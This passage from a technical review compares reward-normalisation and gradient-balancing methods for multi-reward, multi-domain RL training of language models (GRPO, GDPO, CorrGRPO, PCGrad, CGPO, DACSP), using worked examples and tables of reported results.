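Each is non-zero, but with equal weights they add up to zero for every rollout, and the third step can't change that. The same happens in any group where two equally weighted rewards have a constant total, $r_2 = c - r_1$, because the two rewards then have the same standard deviation and opposite distances from their means.

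Three rewards don't necessarily cancel. With $r_1 = (1,1,0,0)$, $r_2 = (0,0,1,0)$ and $r_3 = (0,0,0,1)$, GDPO gives the four rollouts −0.13, −0.13, 0.13 and 0.13 before the third step. However, the positive values only go to the rollouts that earned the rarer rewards, and the developer may not value those rewards more than the common one.

Unequal weights also prevent cancellation in the three-rollout example, but this works under GRPO too, because the weighted totals then differ. GDPO's benefit over GRPO is therefore narrower than the paper's count of distinct advantage values suggests. GDPO can separate some rollouts that get the same advantage under GRPO, but the extra distinctions are useful only if they match what the developer wants.

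### When one failure gets too much weight

Dividing by the standard deviation penalizes rare failures heavily. If 15 of 16 rollouts pass a format check, each pass gets an advantage of 0.25 and the one failure gets −3.75. Likewise, if only one of 16 answers is correct, it gets 3.75 and each of the others gets −0.25.

Suppose eight of the 16 answers are correct, including the malformed one. Its accuracy advantage is 0.97, so its combined advantage before the third step is −2.78, while each wrong but well-formatted answer gets −0.72. The update therefore discourages the correct answer almost four times as strongly as the wrong ones. GRPO with equal weights would give both kinds of answer an advantage of −0.85.

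A smaller format weight solves this. With a weight of 0.1, the correct but malformed answer gets 0.59 and the wrong but well-formatted ones get −0.94. Any weight below about 0.48 ranks the malformed correct answer above the wrong ones in this group, but a rarer formatting failure in a larger group would need a smaller weight.

The tool-calling example shows the same reversal. GDPO stops the correctness score from drowning out the format reward, but it overshoots:

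| Correctness | Format | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | −0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| −3 | 1 | −1.24 | −0.66 |

The best tool call now has a negative advantage, and a poor one has a positive advantage.

Whether such a strong reaction is a fault depends on what the reward measures. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, treats it as a strength, because safety violations are rare and should still influence the update. A reward that checks for a missing tag rarely warrants such a strong reaction.

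### NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. The scores are averages of five runs on the BFCLv3 benchmark.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
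| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO was better on both measures for both models, though its lead was much smaller than the gain from training with either method.

The run without the standard deviation removes one source of lost information. It reached a correctness reward similar to GDPO's, but the policy never learned the format, possibly because GRPO's division turns a format difference into a full-sized advantage whenever the correctness scores in a group are equal. Without the division, that difference counts for at most 1, while correctness differences in other groups can be as large as 6. The same rescaling that makes a small format weight ineffective may therefore allow GRPO to learn the format here.

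### Mathematics and code

In mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. The results on AIME, the test on which all three models most often exceeded the limit before training, show what the length limit cost:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
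|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over 4,000 tokens | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over 4,000 tokens | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over 4,000 tokens | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both made the answers much shorter but reduced accuracy somewhat, GDPO by less. Across three models and five tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper overstates the accuracy results when it says that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO.

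The difference is largest for the smallest model, whose GRPO run became unstable after about 400 steps. Its correctness reward fell, and its longest answers got longer. The paper doesn't mention repeated runs for mathematics, so it is hard to tell how often GRPO would fail this way.

For code, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems for 400 steps. One pair of runs used the share of tests passed and a length reward, and the other added a reward for code that runs without errors. Averaged over the four test sets, the results were:

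| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Over the length limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Two | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three | GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO mainly improved the share of tests passed. With three, that share was almost the same for both methods, and GDPO's gains were shorter answers and fewer errors. Adding the third reward to GDPO reduced errors but lowered the share of tests passed by 1.4 points, so separate normalisation doesn't remove the conflict between rewards.

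### Why changing the weights failed to protect accuracy

In the mathematics runs, the policy learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped at first. This happened with both methods, because shortening an answer is much easier than solving a harder problem. Developers normally respond by giving accuracy a larger share of the weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the accuracy weight at 1 and lowering the length weight. They also tried gating the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it.

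Each cell gives the accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of answers over 4,000 tokens. Before training, these were 55.4 and 85.6 per cent.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
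| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Without the gate, fewer than 5 per cent of answers exceeded the limit even with a length weight of 0.25, and neither GRPO nor GDPO regained the accuracy of the untrained model. This is partly because only the length reward can differ between answers when every answer in a group is wrong. In that case, GRPO cancels out the length weight. GDPO keeps it, but the update still favours short answers and no other reward counteracts this.

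The size of the rewards also favours short answers. Let $p_s$ be the chance of solving a problem within the limit, $p_\ell$ the chance with a longer answer, and $w$ the length weight. A short answer earns $p_s + w$ on average and a long one earns $p_\ell$, so the long answer is worthwhile only if

$$p_\ell - p_s > w$$

With a weight of 1, no increase in the chance of success is large enough to make the extra tokens worthwhile. With a weight of 0.25, the increase has to exceed 25 percentage points, so a policy that solves a hard problem 10 per cent of the time with a short answer has to solve it more than 35 per cent of the time with a long one.

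With the gate, a short answer earns $p_s(1+w)$, so a long answer is worthwhile if

$$p_\ell > p_s(1+w)$$

For the same problem and a weight of 0.25, the long answer now needs only a 12.5 per cent chance of success. On an easy problem that the policy solves 90 per cent of the time with a short answer, the threshold is above 100 per cent, so the short answer still has the higher expected reward. Both algorithms rescale the rewards, so these thresholds are only a guide, but they fit the results. In the gated runs, no more than 6.4 per cent of answers exceeded the limit on MATH, compared with up to 51.2 per cent on AIME, a much harder test.

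The gate improves accuracy but lets more answers exceed the length limit. With GDPO and a weight of 1, adding the gate raised average accuracy across all five tests from 68.8 to 70.4 per cent and the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 4.9 per cent. Changing the weight also had a steadier effect on length with the gate.

Liu and colleagues' claim that GRPO did not become more accurate with the looser limit holds only when the weights are equal. At a weight of 1, GRPO averaged 68.3 per cent across the five tests with or without the gate. At each lower weight, the gate added about 2 points. At a weight of 0.25, gated GRPO averaged 70.6 per cent and gated GDPO 71.2, so most of the improvement came from the gate and the weight rather than from GDPO. GDPO helped more clearly with length, as 13.8 per cent of its answers exceeded the limit, compared with 20.2 per cent for GRPO.

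### Results from other groups

Three other groups tested separate normalisation as part of a larger method, and all three found that it helped. The largest effect comes from image captioning. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B at Apple with rewards for accurate claims, coverage of a reference caption and good writing:

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DCScore (accuracy and coverage) | CaptionQA (usefulness) | CapArena (preference) |
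|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| Rewards summed first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |

When the researchers summed the rewards first, the trained model was worse than the original on every test. Its captions also shrank from 131 to 96 on the paper's length measure, while the full method's grew to 203. All three rewards lie between 0 and 1, so different numerical ranges can't explain the harm, but different spreads or conflicts between the rewards could. A single comparison can't separate these causes, and the paper doesn't present the result as an average of several runs.

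*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, which generates several tokens at once, for both accuracy and speed. When the two rewards weren't normalised separately, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, dropped from 90.3 to 85.3 per cent, and speed from 5.58 to 4.96 tokens per pass through the network. Removing an extra loss that trained the model to imitate its own correct answers lowered accuracy more, to 80.7 per cent.

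In *Two is better than one* (2026), Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics without reference answers. One reward measured how many rollouts in the group agreed on the final answer, and the other how confident the model was in its tokens. When the researchers summed the rewards before normalising them, the confidence reward contributed about ten times as much to the update as the agreement reward, and accuracy was lower. Normalising them separately, as GDPO does, corrected the imbalance, but the policy still exploited both rewards and degenerated after about 240 steps. It remained stable to the end of the 340-step run only when the researchers also penalised changes to the 2 per cent of tokens that reduced entropy most.

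Hu, Jing and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO more directly, using the seven coding rewards. The table gives the average share of problems solved at the first attempt on four coding tests, along with the result for their own method, CorrGRPO:

| Qwen2.5-Coder model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
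| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO and GRPO scored nearly the same on the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the largest. This is weaker evidence for GDPO than the captioning result. It comes from researchers with no stake in GDPO, although they had their own method to promote.

Verma trained a search agent with five rewards, for answer quality, support from sources, cost, redundancy and the number of actions. He tried four ways of normalising the rewards separately, and none beat a single gated reward. His method shares the name GDPO with NVIDIA's but is his own variant.

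The runs don't justify Verma's conclusion that this is a clean negative. He has no measurement for the first version, the second crashed or became unstable, and the third ran out of memory at about step 213. Only the fourth comes close to a clean negative, because it showed no learning by about step 250. The successful baseline also used a separate technique to control entropy, so it differed from these runs in more than how it combined rewards.

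His explanation is still worth taking seriously. He points out that the rewards weren't independent, because an agent that searches more tends to give better answers but also costs more. If answer quality and the cost penalty move in opposite directions, giving them the same spread can make them cancel, as in the example with three rollouts. A gate avoids some of this by applying the cost penalty only when the answer is good enough.

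### Changing the denominator

CorrGRPO keeps the weighted total and changes only what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the rewards' variances and all the covariances between them, so rewards with a large spread dominate GRPO's denominator. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1:

$$A^{(j)} = \frac{\sum_k \big(r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

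Here $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$ in the group, each $r_k$ already includes its weight, and rewards that don't vary count as zero. In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator above zero.

For $r_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ and $r_2 = (0,1,1,0)$, the correlation is −0.58 and the denominator is about 0.92. The advantages are 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 and −0.82, so the working program is still tied with the two short failures. CorrGRPO preserves every tie that GDPO is designed to break, yet it scored higher than GDPO at all four model sizes. Breaking ties may therefore matter less than Liu and colleagues suggest.

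CorrGRPO's results may also be due to its denominator, which is 1 when only one reward varies, so that reward's weight no longer cancels. The coding experiment gave format, syntax and compilation weights of 0.05, and GRPO would have scaled those small rewards up to full size whenever nothing else varied.

### Constraints and adaptive weights

Some requirements are better expressed as targets than as weights. A developer may want 95 per cent of answers to be well formatted, with no extra credit for exceeding that. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that adjusts the weight automatically. It computes a separate advantage for each reward, as GDPO does, and after every batch updates the weight $\lambda_k$ of each requirement:

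$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(c_k - \bar r_k)\big)$$

The target is $c_k$, the batch average is $\bar r_k$, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. If 80 per cent of answers are well formatted, the target is 95 per cent and $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.015. Once the batch average exceeds the target, the weight falls and can reach zero.

Adding several rewards for the same answer works poorly if the training software sums them before normalising. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that every reward then shares a denominator, so changing the weight of one constraint also changes the relative influence of the others. In the paper's experiments, combining standardised advantages instead made the weights more stable.

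Other methods adapt the weights without a target. *DVAO* (2026) bases them on how much each reward varies, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) bases them on how far the policy has already mastered each reward. The second method addresses the format example with 15 passes out of 16, where GDPO gives the one failure a very large penalty when the policy has almost learned the rule. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* combines GDPO with a simpler schedule that gradually increases the weight of one reward during training.

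A fixed schedule requires the developer to know which reward the policy will learn first, which isn't always obvious. *SAW* (2026), which adjusts weights according to the stage of training, reports a GRPO run on the tool-calling task in which the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. A developer who expected the policy to learn format first and reduced the weight of that reward early would have weakened the reward that the policy still had more to learn from.

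## How domains share one training update

GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, but all the prompts in a batch change the same parameters. Each domain contributes a *gradient*, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which a small change would raise that domain's objective fastest. The training software adds the gradients and changes the parameters in the direction of the sum.

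When half of each batch is mathematics and half is conversation, the two domains rarely have equal influence on the update, because their pass rates, answer lengths, reward scales and gradients differ.

### Pass rates

A rough measure of a group's influence is its mean absolute advantage, the average size of its advantages regardless of sign. If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct and the rewards are binary, it equals

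$$2\sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)\frac{G-1}{G}}$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Mean absolute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.68 | −0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between domains is wider than the table shows. If the policy solves a prompt one time in 16 on average, 36 per cent of the prompt's groups contain no correct answer, and the mean absolute advantage over many groups is only about 0.36. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the mean is about 0.94.

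Filtering out zero-variance groups, as DAPO does, can skew the batch further. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that string puzzles from the ARC family produced far more of these groups than zebra puzzles. Suppose a batch contains answers to 64 prompts from each of two domains, with one group per prompt, and that 20 per cent of the groups in the first domain and 75 per cent in the second have zero variance. Filtering leaves 51 groups from the first domain and 16 from the second, so the first domain now makes up 76 per cent of the batch.

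Ramesh and colleagues correct the imbalance by sampling more prompts from domains that lose more groups to the filter. If $z_k$ is the intended share of domain $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the fraction of its groups that the filter removes, they sample prompts in proportion to $z_k/(1-\rho_k)$, with a cap on the correction. In the example, about three quarters of the prompts would come from the second domain, and the filtered batch would be evenly split. The drawback is that most of the computation then goes to the domain with the most discarded rollouts. Ramesh and colleagues report that their full method raised accuracy on the weakest of nine tasks by 16 points over GRPO, but the method also shifts training towards weak tasks, so the gain can't be attributed to the sampling correction alone.

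### Answer lengths

Long answers can also give a domain more weight, depending on how the software averages the loss. For example, a batch might contain equal numbers of 8,000-token mathematics answers and 1,000-token chat answers, all with advantages of the same size.

| How the software averages | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Over each answer, then over answers | 50% | 50% |
| Over all tokens in a group, then over groups | 50% | 50% |
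| Over all tokens in the batch | 89% | 11% |
| Sum over tokens, divided by a constant | 89% | 11% |

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each answer, so when mathematics answers are eight times as long as chat answers, each mathematics token counts one eighth as much as a chat token. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by a constant instead, which gives every token the same weight and mathematics eight times the total weight of chat. It also drops the division by the standard deviation.

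"Token-level loss" is ambiguous. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) both give formulas that divide by the number of tokens in a group of answers to the same prompt. A long answer then outweighs a short one in its group, but a domain with long answers gets no extra weight. Software that divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch also gives more weight to domains with long answers.

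The effects of length and pass rate multiply. If rewards are binary in both domains, and each mathematics group has eight correct answers out of 16 while each chat group has one, averaging over the batch gives mathematics more than 16 times the weight of chat in the loss. The gradients may differ by more or less than this, because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel.

### Scaling advantages by domain

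Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, a domain with larger rewards doesn't get larger advantages. Dropping the division lets larger rewards produce larger advantages, and it also widens the gap caused by different pass rates. Between groups with eight correct answers and groups with one, that gap grows from a factor of about two to more than four.

One alternative is to normalise advantages within each domain, a method that *AgentRL* (2025) introduced and *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) still uses. It takes each token's advantage, subtracts the mean over all tokens that the policy wrote in that domain, and divides by their standard deviation. Normalising over all domains together would be worse. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) explains that good actions in a domain with low average returns could then get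 negative advantages, although GRPO largely avoids this by first subtracting each prompt's own mean.

Even within one domain, subtracting the mean advantage can reinforce wrong answers when answer lengths vary. Suppose that a domain has two groups of four answers in the batch. In one group, the only correct answer has 1,000 tokens and an advantage of 1.5, and the three wrong answers have 3,000 tokens each and advantages of −0.5. In the other group, all four answers are wrong, so their 10,000 tokens have advantages of zero. Over all 20,000 tokens, the mean advantage is −0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.45. After normalisation, every token in the all-wrong group has an advantage of 0.33, so the update reinforces all four of its answers.

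Lv and colleagues avoid this problem. They subtract only the prompt's own mean and divide by a spread that all prompts in the domain share:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\sigma_{\text{domain}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{domain}} = \sqrt{\text{average of } \sigma_u^2 \text{ over the domain's prompts } u}$$

Here $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for prompt $u$. Advantages in an all-wrong group stay at zero, and prompts with more varied results keep larger advantages than others in their domain. Lv and colleagues compared methods on nine long-document tasks with different kinds of reward. They measured how much the mean absolute advantage varied between tasks, as a fraction of its average. The variation was 0.54 with no division, 0.34 with GRPO and 0.18 with their method.

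The effect on test scores was small. On long-document tests, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.0 before training on their dataset, 62.2 after training with plain GRPO, and 63.0 with the full method, which also gives more weight to rare successes on hard prompts. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics and chat averaged 41.9 with *AgentRL*'s normalisation and 40.4 without it.

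*Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this normalisation ignores how far the policy has progressed in each domain. The normalisation can also amplify noise. If only 4 per cent of a domain's tokens belong to groups with mixed results, dividing by the domain's standard deviation makes those tokens' advantages about five times as large, including any that come from verifier errors.

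### A larger gradient doesn't mean more learning

Domains with similar advantages can still have very different gradients, because a gradient also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the probability of each token. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. They sampled every task equally often. One set of runs mixed programming, number puzzles, mathematics and questions about financial reports, and another mixed three mathematics datasets of different difficulty.

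Random errors increase the measured size of a gradient, so a domain with noisy rewards would seem to have a larger gradient than it does. To correct for this, the researchers split each task's answers into two halves, computed a gradient from each, and took the *inner product* of the two, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, they cancel on average, and the inner product estimates the gradient's squared size. To save computation, the researchers used only the last attention block of the network.

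For the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics, yet programming had one of the smallest gains in training reward. In the other mixture, the squared gradient norm for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other domains, yet arithmetic gained the least in the second half of training. The square root of 33 is about 5.7, so arithmetic in effect trained with a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high.

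Reward gains in different domains are hard to compare, and the model had little left to learn in arithmetic, where it ended with more than 99 per cent accuracy. But Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger. If large gradients marked the best opportunities to learn, this should have raised the average score. It lowered the average in five of six comparisons:

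| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, sampling by gradient | Mathematics only, equal sampling | Mathematics only, sampling by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Advantages, rewards and answer lengths did not explain the differences in gradient size between tasks either. Within a task, larger advantages were associated with larger gradients, but tasks with the same mean absolute advantage had gradients of very different sizes. Scaling advantages by domain therefore does not guarantee that the domains influence the update equally.

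Gradient size is a poor guide to which domain has more room to improve, as a simple case shows. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best parameter value and $c$ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, then the squared gradient is $c^2x^2$, which is $2c$ times the remaining loss. With a curvature of 10 and a remaining loss of 0.05, the squared gradient is 1. With a curvature of 1 and a remaining loss of 0.5, it is also 1, although the second domain has ten times as much left to gain. Within one domain, $c$ stays the same, so a larger gradient does mean more room to improve. Wu and colleagues give a more general version of this argument, but real networks don't satisfy its assumptions exactly.

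### When gradients conflict

Two domains' gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small step that helps one domain then hurts the other. Imagine a model with two parameters, where the gradient for code is $(4, 0)$ and the gradient for chat is $(-1, 1)$. Their inner product is

$$4 \times (-1) + 0 \times 1 = -4$$

so they conflict. Their sum is $(3, 1)$, and its inner product with the chat gradient is −2, so the combined update makes chat worse. If the code gradient were only $(1, 0)$, the two would still conflict, but the sum would be $(0, 1)$, which improves chat and leaves code unchanged. A conflict does the most damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other.

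PCGrad, a method from 2020, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

and likewise for $g_2$. In the example, the code gradient becomes $(2, 2)$, the chat gradient becomes $(0, 1)$, and their sum is $(2, 3)$. The inner products of this sum with the original gradients are 8 for code and 1 for chat, so a small enough step improves both. Code still benefits far more, because the projection doesn't equalise the gradients' sizes. As *MCPDisCo* (2026) cautions, it also doesn't guarantee steady improvement with steps of ordinary size or noisy gradients.

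Cai and colleagues found frequent conflicts between mathematics and chat when they trained Llama-3.1-8B. Because the conflicts varied across the network, they applied PCGrad separately to each module, such as one layer's attention block. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B on 11 tests after training on both domains:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mixing | 40.4 |
| Advantages normalised by domain | 41.9 |
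| PCGrad on the whole network | 44.2 |
| PCGrad on each module | 44.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from PCGrad itself, and applying it module by module adds only 0.7 points. About two thirds of the total gain comes from one conversation test, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. The mathematics average rose by only 1.1 points.

Conflicts also occur in on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) uses several teachers and links these conflicts to disagreement between the teachers. As disagreement increased, the conflict rate rose from 24 to 40 per cent in mathematics and from 46 to 76 per cent in medicine.

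### Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization

In *Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take another approach. Instead of computing all the gradients at the same point and correcting them afterwards, their method, CGPO, lets each domain respond to the steps that the others have just taken:

1. The policy writes answers in every domain, and the software computes GRPO advantages as usual.
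2. The software draws a small batch from each domain and puts the domains in random order.
3. It updates the parameters on the first domain, computes the next domain's gradient at the new parameters, updates again, and continues through the list. It scales each step by the domain's share of the examples.
4. It returns to the starting parameters and moves α times the total distance in the same direction. The researchers used α = 1.2.

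Suppose that chat does best when a parameter equals 1, and that its gradient is 4 at 0 and falls linearly to zero at 1. If the mathematics step moves the parameter from 0 to 0.2, the chat gradient drops to 3.2 because the parameter is already closer to 1. If the mathematics step moves it to −0.2 instead, the chat gradient rises to 4.8, which produces a larger correction towards 1. With ordinary mixing, the chat gradient would be 4 in both cases. Liang and colleagues show that, averaged over random orders, this effect also moves the parameters towards regions where the domains' gradients agree more.

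They trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models on about 20,000 examples of mathematics, code, science and creative writing. Omni-Thinker is the method from *OMNI-THINKER*, which trains on domains in a planned order, self-paced learning goes from easy to hard examples, and FAMO balances the domains' progress. The scores are averages over seven tests:

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixing | 49.0 | 56.6 |
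| Omni-Thinker | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| Self-paced learning | 48.6 | 56.2 |
| FAMO | 49.0 | 57.3 |
| CGPO | 50.4 | 59.6 |

CGPO took only 4 to 8 per cent more time than ordinary mixing and gained 3 points on the larger model. But about a third of that gain comes from GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test, where the score rose from 19.7 to 26.8 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

The explanation is also less certain than the gain. The 7-billion-parameter model still scored 58.5 with a fixed order of domains, so nearly two thirds of the improvement over ordinary mixing doesn't depend on the random order. Four small steps might move the parameters further than one large step. Liang and colleagues scale the steps to prevent this, but scaling the gradient has little effect with an optimiser such as Adam, which largely cancels the gradient's overall size. Ordinary mixing with a higher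 learning rate would have tested this possibility, but it isn't among the four baselines.

### Protecting what earlier stages learned

Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *CARE-RL*, deal with conflicts between successive stages of training. Their method, Direction-Aware Capability Subspace Projection (DACSP), records how the parameters moved in earlier domains and adjusts later updates accordingly:

1. Train on the first domain as usual, then subtract the old parameters from the new ones.
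2. In each layer, split this change into separate directions with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts ordered by size. Keep the largest parts, enough to cover 95 per cent of the squared change.
3. Combine the directions from all earlier domains into a set at right angles to one another, with the positive sign pointing the way that earlier training moved.
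4. In later stages, measure how far each proposed update moves along every stored direction. Multiply forward movement by 1.2 and backward movement by 0.2, and leave everything else unchanged.

For example, let the stored direction be $(1, 0)$. A proposed update of $(-0.5, 1)$ becomes $(-0.1, 1)$, which keeps most of the earlier progress and all of the new learning. An update of $(0.5, 1)$ becomes $(0.6, 1)$.

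Unlike PCGrad, DACSP needs no data from the earlier domains, but it protects every change from training on them, whether or not the change is useful. If instruction-following training also taught the model to pad its answers, DACSP would protect that habit too.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B on instruction following, then chat, then mathematics, with 8,000 prompts for each domain. The Qwen2.5-7B comparison is hard to trust because 11 of the 16 scores for its two ordinary sequential baselines are identical to scores that Cai and colleagues report for their own sequential runs. Several of these matches are between scores on different tests. The two groups used different training data, so the matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

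For Qwen3-4B, the paper separates the effect of DACSP from that of a new reward model for chat:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 48.3 |
| With DACSP | 49.5 |
| With the new reward model | 49.4 |
| With both | 50.7 |

DACSP therefore accounts for about half of the 2.4-point gain. On its own, it scored about the same as two other baselines, module-by-module PCGrad at 49.3 and a method that distils each domain's best checkpoint back into the model at 49.8. Zhang and colleagues also report that the average drop in score on earlier domains shrank from 1.5 to 0.7 points, but the run with the 1.5-point drop lacked both DACSP and the new reward model. Blocking all movement along the stored directions reduced the drop to 0.4 points but lowered the average score to 48.7, because later domains could no longer build on earlier ones.

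### Evidence from larger models

These comparisons all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the runs lasted a few hundred steps. Cai and colleagues doubled the length of their runs and found that module-by-module PCGrad kept its lead. Lv and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, but they ran their detailed comparison of algorithms on their 4-billion-parameter model. Liang and colleagues measured CGPO's running time, rather than its accuracy, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which describes a 15-billion-parameter model, takes the simpler precaution of adjusting the sampling to keep the intended mixture of five domains, without changing the gradients.

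Memory could become an obstacle for PCGrad in larger models. A gradient has as many entries as the model has trainable parameters, and PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every domain. Liang and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried it with four domains, whereas Cai and colleagues report negligible overhead with software that splits the gradients across processors. The number of gradient comparisons per update also grows quickly, from 12 with four domains to 380 with 20.

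## How training on one domain affects the others

To find out whether domains help or hurt one another, researchers train one copy of a model on each domain alone and another on the mixture, then test every copy on every domain. Let $s_{0j}$ be the starting model's score in domain $j$, $s_{ij}$ its score after training on domain $i$, and $s_{\text{mix},j}$ its score after training on the mixture. Two differences matter:

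$$\text{transfer from } i \text{ to } j = s_{ij}-s_{0j} \qquad\qquad \text{effect of mixing on } j = s_{\text{mix},j}-s_{jj}$$

Negative transfer is also called interference. The two measures can disagree, because a domain that has no effect on another when trained on alone may still help it as part of a mixture. The effect of mixing also depends on whether researchers hold fixed the examples from domain $j$, the total number of examples or the amount of computation.

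### Guru's six domains

Cheng and colleagues ran this experiment on copies of the Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each copy on either 3,000 examples from one of Guru's six domains or all 18,000 examples together, and stopped when its accuracy levelled off.

Performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training data came from another domain. Performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little without training data from those domains, although the larger model made modest gains on tables. Scores on the easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and HumanEval, rose readily after training on other domains, while scores on the harder ones, AIME (mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming), changed much less.

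The mixed run used the same 3,000 examples as each single-domain run, plus 15,000 from other domains. It matched or beat the single-domain runs on most tests, so the extra domains did little harm. The experiment doesn't test whether mixing makes better use of a fixed budget.

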